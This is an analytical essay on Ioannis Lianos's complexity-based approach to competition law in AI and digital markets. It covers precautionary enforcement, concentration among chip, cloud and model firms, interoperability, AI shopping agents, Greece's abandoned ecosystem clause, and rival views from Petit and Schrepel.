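Exclusion builds up through ordinary business practices along the AI value chain. Developers of foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, need specialised chips, mostly from Nvidia, and usually rent computing power from a cloud company. They also need data, but Lianos notes that freely available data may run out and that models can deteriorate when trained on other models' output. A firm with its own data, or enough money to license it, therefore has an advantage. Cloud companies may charge customers heavily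 for moving data elsewhere, keep a partner's model exclusive to their own cloud, or build that model into software people already use.

Lianos complains that authorities mostly apply conventional theories of exclusion to AI markets and have done little to adapt them to machine learning. But his own list is mostly familiar practices such as tying, exclusive contracts and refusals to deal. The main addition is a feedback loop in which users supply data that improve the model and attract more users. He also reports the view that a model's performance is essentially fixed once training ends, so new users do not improve it immediately. The speed of the loop therefore depends on how quickly the developer retrains the model or builds a better service around it.

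### Acting before the evidence is complete

Lianos would base the response on how much the authority knows. The table paraphrases his three situations and gives illustrative examples in the last column.

| What the authority knows | Response | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing firm about the possible harms, which would be impossible or very costly to contain | Strong measures, including prohibition | Autonomous pricing agents that nobody can audit |
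| The possible harms, but not their likelihood | A rule for a class of cases that shifts the burden of proof, with stepwise remedies | Exclusive deals between the largest cloud companies and leading model developers |
| The possible harms and their likelihood | Ordinary case-by-case analysis, perhaps with higher standards of evidence | A merger of two established sellers of accounting software |

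For the exclusive deals, the authority would presume harm unless the firms showed otherwise. It might first require them to report their terms, then to give rivals access, and only then ban exclusivity, learning from each step. It would accept more mistaken interventions to miss fewer real harms.

Prohibition is the weakest part of this scheme. Elsewhere in the article, Lianos says precaution requires credible scientific evidence of a threat. If an authority has no evidence of what the harm might be, it can hardly know that the harm could not be contained.

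Milder forms of precaution have a long history in competition law. The US Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially, and the Supreme Court later said Congress was concerned "with probabilities, not certainties". Authorities also protect potential competitors that have not yet entered a market. EU courts accept potential effects as evidence of abuse but reject purely hypothetical ones.

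The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle leads to paralysis, because it requires action even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, yet the action may also create risks. Lianos replies that an authority can compare the risks on both sides and count lost benefits among the harms of regulation. This avoids paralysis, but it brings back much of the weighing of costs and benefits that he wanted to replace, and the authority still lacks the probabilities needed to do it.

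Aurelien Portuese fears that precaution will harm innovation and proposes an "innovation principle" to balance it. Lianos answers that precaution can protect innovation by keeping several technological paths open. He wants the law to consider the direction of innovation as well as its amount, and wants experts and affected members of the public to discuss both.

He is right that a monopolist can close off a line of research, but an authority can too. Suppose it blocks the exclusive cloud deal, and the developer shuts down because it can no longer pay for computing power. Lifting the ban two years later would not bring the team back. This error is harder to notice than a monopoly because nobody sees the product the team would have built. In *What happens when digital competition policy meets AI?*, Daniel Pryor adds that mistaken interventions could undermine the safe development of frontier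 AI.

Lianos's replies therefore justify temporary, reversible measures, such as reporting duties that expire, better than they justify bans. The cep policy paper *Competition in Generative AI* proposes partly automated monthly market assessments by the European Commission and faster merger reviews for major AI partnerships. Regular assessments would supply some of the missing evidence.

### Where AI markets are concentrated

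Model development has not tipped so far. In *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and models stay at this frontier for only a few months. An authority that presumed in early 2024 that the leaders would soon be out of reach would have been wrong about the next two years.

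These figures don't rule out tipping later. Good data on market shares are scarce, and a developer may offer an excellent model without winning many customers. AI agents also process much more text per task, so a task may become more expensive even as the price per unit of text falls. The OECD warns that AI that helps improve itself and selective access to the best models could still entrench the leaders.

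Concentration is much greater upstream. In 2023 Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the main chips for AI, and three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* traces the bottleneck further back to the chip manufacturer TSMC. AI chips took 9 per cent of its N3 process output in 2025, and their share is forecast to reach 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. This scarcity differs from tipping because each new customer makes TSMC's capacity harder to get, whereas each new user makes a tipping platform more attractive.

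According to *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025), tipping is more likely downstream, especially with AI agents and on phones, where a company can build a model into the operating system. The OECD also names tipping as a risk only for applications. Both views fit Lianos's emphasis on ecosystems and suggest that authorities should not apply the same presumption to the whole value chain.

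Evidence from across the economy similarly suggests that market power may come more from producing AI than from using it. *Competition in the age of AI*, a July 2026 OECD study by Calligaris and colleagues, found no significant link between adopting non-generative AI and greater market power. But AI-related patenting was associated with faster growth in markups, the gap between price and cost, particularly in information and communication technology. Large incumbents also frequently bought AI start-ups. The links with market power are only correlations, however, and firms with growing markups may have more money for research. Markups also don't measure architectural power that leaves prices and costs unchanged.

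### Scaling laws and interoperability

Interoperability, which lets different firms' products work together, is a more specific remedy than general precaution. In *'Scaling Laws' and Interoperability as the Backbone of the Digital Economy*, Economides, Lianos and Makridis (2025) examine when the law should require it. They attribute market concentration to "supermodular" relationships, in which more of one input raises the gain from another. Suppose a dataset is worth €2 million to a developer with little computing power and €5 million to one with a lot. The larger developer can outbid the smaller one and extend its lead.

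Economides and colleagues would use interoperability to weaken the connections that entrench a firm while preserving those that improve quality, safety and innovation. They acknowledge that interoperability can weaken useful connections, create security and privacy risks, and reduce the incentive to invest. An authority would still have to tell harmful connections from useful ones, and the same connection may be both.

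Their use of "scaling laws" needs some care. In machine learning, the term refers to the regular improvement of models as developers add data, parameters and computing power, with each addition usually bringing a smaller gain. Economides and colleagues write of "superlinear returns to scale", in which doubling the inputs more than doubles the result. AI could have such returns commercially if a slightly better model won most customers, but that is a separate claim, and the OECD's finding of eight developers at a constantly changing frontier gives it little support so far.

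### Agents that buy for their users

AI agents that buy for their users offer a partial test of the 2019 prediction about digital assistants, though Lianos does not make this comparison. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI & Antitrust* (2026) describes agents that increasingly negotiate, buy and set prices for firms and consumers. In July, a national competition authority published a report on the practices of agent developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority released report on competition in the AI agents sector* (2026).

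Lianos was right that software would start choosing for buyers, but there is no good evidence yet that each customer's personalised market tips to one firm. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, incumbents build AI into their own ecosystems to keep users, while new entrants try to get their AI onto many platforms.

Agents could also reduce a platform's power. Suppose someone asks an agent for running shoes under €100. A retailer's agent might search only that retailer's shop, but an independent agent could compare many shops and ignore the order in which the retailer displays its goods. Price would then matter more, whereas Lianos expected it to lose its central role. He did cite a related idea in a 2019 footnote, Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren's suggestion that consumers could use their own algorithms to counter those of firms.

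Much depends on how strongly a shopper's history ties them to one agent. Authorities can investigate this more easily than the effect of a search ranking, because they can use the agents directly. They could give an established agent and a new one the same shopping list for the same volunteers, and measure how long the new agent takes to find equally good products at equally low prices.

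## How have lawmakers and other scholars responded?

Lianos had an unusual chance to write his ideas into law when, as president of the Greek competition authority, he also chaired the committee that drafted a reform of the country's competition act. The government published the bill on 6 August 2021 and gave the public two weeks to comment. The bill was meant to implement an EU directive that strengthens national competition authorities, but it also contained a new Article 2A, which prohibited the abuse of power "in an ecosystem of structural importance for competition".

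### The Greek ecosystem clause

DLA Piper's *Special competition rules on digital ecosystems* (2021), a law firm's analysis, sets out the bill's definitions. The bill defined an ecosystem as either a network of largely interdependent activities by different firms that target the same group of users, or a platform that connects such activities. A platform could be an intermediary between users, or an infrastructure on which firms develop and supply interdependent products. Read literally, these definitions might include an airport, whose airlines, shops and car-hire desks all serve the same travellers.

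The test of structural importance therefore had to be the main limit on which firms the rule covered. A firm did not need to be dominant in any market. The authority would consider the ecosystem's economic strength compared with a sector of the Greek economy, its access to business users and sensitive data, and how much other firms needed it to reach Greek suppliers and customers. It would also consider the whole business model and any good reasons the firm gave for its conduct.

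Under the bill, an ecosystem would not count as structurally important if its users had at least four independent and viable alternatives. The law firm DLA Piper describes this as a cut-off, whereas Lianos describes a presumption of importance that the four alternatives would rebut. The bill's impact assessment did not explain why the number was four, and DLA Piper thought some might see it as arbitrary. The result could also depend on which users the authority considered. For example, a traveller can compare rooms on half a dozen websites, but a small island hotel may get nearly all its online bookings from two of them.

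Hotels were one of the main reasons for the clause. Tourism contributes about a quarter of Greek GDP, and Business Daily's *The crucial battle over supervision of ecosystems* gives Airbnb, Booking.com and Expedia as examples of platforms that influence much of Greek tourism without necessarily dominating a market. They also fell outside the criteria for "gatekeepers" in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes a fixed list of duties on the largest platforms. That gap narrowed in May 2024, when the European Commission designated Booking.com as a gatekeeper.

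The clause never became law. People at the authority told Business Daily that the Ministry of Development had deleted it from the bill, and Lianos later blamed "opposition from telecom oligopoly and business interests". His explanation is puzzling at first, because he had said publicly that the clause had nothing to do with telecoms and that the August text left the telecoms regulator's responsibilities in place.

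But the bill had also become part of a dispute over who should enforce competition law against phone companies. ΕΚΠΟΙΖΩ's *Νομοσχέδιο ‘Εκσυγχρονισμός του Δικαίου Ανταγωνισμού για την Ψηφιακή Εποχή’* (2021) is a letter in which Greek and European consumer groups urged the minister to send the bill to parliament. They argued that it would let the competition authority intervene in telecoms, and cited a study ranking the Greek mobile market the most expensive in the EU. They did not mention the ecosystem clause. Phone companies therefore had a reason to fight the bill whatever they thought of Article 2A, though they may also have worried that a phone network would count as infrastructure for other firms' services.

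Lianos's explanation is plausible, but it is one side's account. Business Daily relies on him and on unnamed people at his authority, and reports no reasons from the ministry or the companies. Businesses were divided, since the tourism confederation SETE supported the clause. Opponents could have made a reasonable case against it. DLA Piper, which welcomed the reform as a major step, accepted that such flexible rules reduce legal certainty. The clause would also have given new powers to an authority whose president had led the drafting.

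The final act, Law 4886/2022, took effect on 24 January 2022, according to the legal directory Chambers. Its new Article 1A forbids firms from inviting competitors to collude and from announcing future prices to them. The law's table of contents, published by the Hellenic Parliament, lists no ecosystem clause in the chapter on infringements.

### Ecosystems in EU and US law

Lianos had already emphasized ecosystems in the 2019 report he led for the BRICS project. He counts 421 uses of the word "ecosystem" in it, compared with 105 in a report for the European Commission from the same year, 98 in a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives, and 15 in the British government's Furman report. He does not adjust these figures for length, so the differences may partly reflect how long each report is. The sections devoted to ecosystem competition and "vertical" power are better evidence that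 the BRICS report had a different emphasis.

EU institutions have since adopted some similar ideas. In 2022 the EU's General Court largely upheld the Commission's decision against Google for restricting how phone makers used Android. The court said that the markets within a digital ecosystem may overlap or depend on one another, and that other ecosystems may constrain them (paragraph 116). It added that an authority may therefore need a "multi-level or multi-directional examination" to judge a firm's strength (paragraph 117). Google appealed, and in June 2025 an Advocate General advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal.

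This resembles Lianos's view that power crosses market boundaries, but the court still treated an ecosystem as a set of relevant markets. Google also made an ecosystem argument in its defence, saying its restrictions kept Android from splitting into incompatible versions, which would have hurt developers and phone makers. The court replied that Android had grown so quickly since the early 2010s that the threat could not plausibly have lasted throughout the period.

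In its 2024 notice on market definition, the Commission takes a more conventional approach than Lianos, who no longer thinks market definition is necessary. In paragraph 104, it suggests that an authority may treat some ecosystems as a core product with secondary products, like a printer and its ink, or treat a bundle of secondary products as its own market. This works better for a phone and the same company's watch than for a phone and thousands of independent apps, and the Commission accepts that some ecosystems fit neither model.

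In the US, taking connections into account has sometimes helped the defendant. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court treated merchants and cardholders as two sides of a single market, so the plaintiffs had to prove net harm across both. If a card company charges a merchant $3 more on a purchase and gives the cardholder $2 in extra rewards, the net loss across both sides is only $1. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that the two services are complements, like petrol and tyres, and belong in separate markets.

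None of this proves that Lianos influenced the courts or the Commission. Scholars of business strategy also wrote about ecosystems, and his definition of an ecosystem comes from a 2018 article by Jacobides and colleagues. The Android case was decided on familiar questions about dominance and exclusion, which would have reached the court without him.

### A rival version of complexity

Complexity science had entered the antitrust debate by 2006, well before Lianos wrote about it. That year the *Antitrust Bulletin* published articles by Gregory Gundlach on complexity science and antitrust, Thomas Horton, who also drew on chaos theory and evolutionary biology, and Joseph Farrell on complexity and diversity. Gundlach and Albert Foer also wrote about a roundtable on the subject at the American Antitrust Institute.

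In *Complexity-minded antitrust*, Petit and Schrepel (2023) nevertheless say that complexity science "was never deployed in an antitrust context". They explain in a footnote that the 2006 articles discussed its usefulness but did not offer a new method. They do not mention Lianos in the article or its reference list. Their claim is too sweeping, because his value chain analysis and measures of power were attempts at a method and came out before their article, though his short 2019 essay might not have met their standard.

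Like Lianos, Petit and Schrepel think neoclassical methods deal badly with feedback loops and increasing returns. They want authorities to examine the surrounding industry and the inside of firms as well as the market itself. In 2004, for example, Netflix competed with Blockbuster and Walmart in DVD rental. Faster internet connections then made streaming possible, and Netflix began to offer it in 2007. By 2013 it was producing shows that competed with those of the big studios. An authority that watched only DVD rental would have missed the forces changing the business.

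Petit and Schrepel think an important purpose of competition law is to keep firms uncertain about their future, because uncertainty pushes them to explore and innovate. Firms can also escape uncertainty by colluding or locking in their customers. They think an authority should therefore ask whether a practice freezes the market or shakes it up. In their view, Apple froze the market around its own technology when it changed its encryption to block songs bought outside iTunes. If a market has frozen, the authority might make the dominant firm share an input with rivals or bar the firm from new lines of business.

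Some scholars are more tolerant of monopoly than Lianos. They argue that a single large firm may be efficient as long as returns are increasing, and that the law should protect the contest to become that firm. The competition authority would intervene once the monopolist had exhausted its increasing returns and a competing system could still deliver more. In extreme cases, it might also control the prices of a monopolist that exploited locked-in users.

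This test could fail in the markets they designed it for. In the earlier example of two platforms, the winner never exhausts its increasing returns, so the authority would never intervene. The losing platform gets no new users, so it has little chance to show that it could do better.

Other parts of the scheme are hard to reconcile. Petit and Schrepel say that laws against mergers to monopoly do not make sense when returns are increasing. Yet they praise a US court for blocking the merger of Staples and Office Depot in 1997, partly because economies of scale would have kept out new chains of office superstores. That merger would have left two large chains rather than one, but elsewhere they give the same reason for tolerating concentration. They also say that bans on price-fixing do not make sense when returns are decreasing, which, taken literally, would excuse cartels in much of the traditional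 economy.

Petit and Schrepel differ from Lianos just as much in their politics. They would leave privacy, financial risk and carbon emissions to specialised regulators, because interest groups can more easily capture an authority that must weigh several objectives. Lianos's polycentric competition law would require authorities to weigh them. In his 2024 study, Lianos lists Lina Khan and Tim Wu, who want stronger action against large companies, among the scholars who share his wish for change. Petit and Schrepel complain that Khan's school ends up with a "big is bad" picture of digital firms.

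### The German Facebook case

In 2019 the German competition authority found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by combining users' data from different sources, including WhatsApp and Instagram. It identified the harm as the excessive amount of data that Facebook obtained from users.

Petit and Schrepel would have asked instead whether the practice strengthened Facebook's dominance or led to new products and more uncertainty. They doubt that it froze the market, because TikTok was competing strongly and Facebook was struggling to attract new users. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a network that most people have already joined will attract few new users even if its existing users cannot easily leave. TikTok's success also doesn't show what rivals could have achieved if Facebook had not combined the data.

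Their question also does not address the original complaint. Suppose Facebook's terms lead 50 of 1,000 users to leave for TikTok. The market has become a little less frozen, but the other 950 have still given up data that they may have wanted to keep.

Under Lianos's approach, the loss of privacy could count as a harm in its own right. An authority would ask whether users had a reasonable alternative, what Facebook could learn from its position between so many people and businesses, and which interests the constitution and privacy law protect. It would not have to prove that the market had stopped changing, but it would still have to decide how much data was too much, which his measures of power cannot determine.

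EU law has moved closer to Lianos on this point. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in the same dispute that a competition authority may take breaches of data protection law into account when it investigates an abuse, as long as it cooperates with the data protection authorities. This is hard to reconcile with a strict division of labour between competition authorities and regulators. But the court was interpreting existing EU law, and its ruling does not depend on any theory of complex systems.

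### What complexity economics leaves out

Lianos has also become more critical of complexity economics. In the 2024 study, he still credits it with "powerful insights", but objects that it tends to treat the economy as something that unfolds on its own or follows from technology. His main example is Arthur, who described the economy as an expression of its technologies. Lianos calls this a "techno-determinist bias" and wants more attention to institutions, including laws, customs and culture. He therefore adds "social" to the usual term and writes of complex adaptive *social* systems.

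Network effects help explain why developers want to be in Apple's app store, but not why a phone should have only one store, which also depends on Apple's contracts and on what the law lets Apple forbid. The EU's Digital Markets Act required Apple to allow other stores on its phones, which changed developers' options without any new invention.

The criticism fits Petit and Schrepel only in part. They say that a 1996 US law that shields websites from liability for users' posts spurred the growth of online intermediaries. They also treat antitrust intervention as an event that can start a feedback loop. In these examples, institutions affect the market mostly from outside, as shocks. Lianos argues that institutions also shape how people and firms deal with one another and what they regard as legitimate. He is less clear about how an authority would use this idea in a case.

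Much of the visible interest in his approach comes from people who have worked with him. In October 2021, while the Greek bill was still under discussion, his authority, the Hellenic Competition Commission, held a public debate titled *Ecosystems & Competition Law*. Three of the seven other speakers, Michael Jacobides, Nicholas Economides and Bruno Carballa-Smichowski, have published with Lianos. The rest included Frédéric Jenny, who chaired the OECD's competition committee. Such collaboration has helped Lianos develop the theory, but independent use would be stronger evidence of acceptance.

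There has been little direct criticism of Lianos's claim that digital markets are complex systems. Critics have mostly challenged positions he shares with many others. Portuese, for instance, criticizes precaution, and supporters of the consumer welfare standard object to giving competition law several goals. Both objections apply equally to people who hold these positions without drawing on complexity science.
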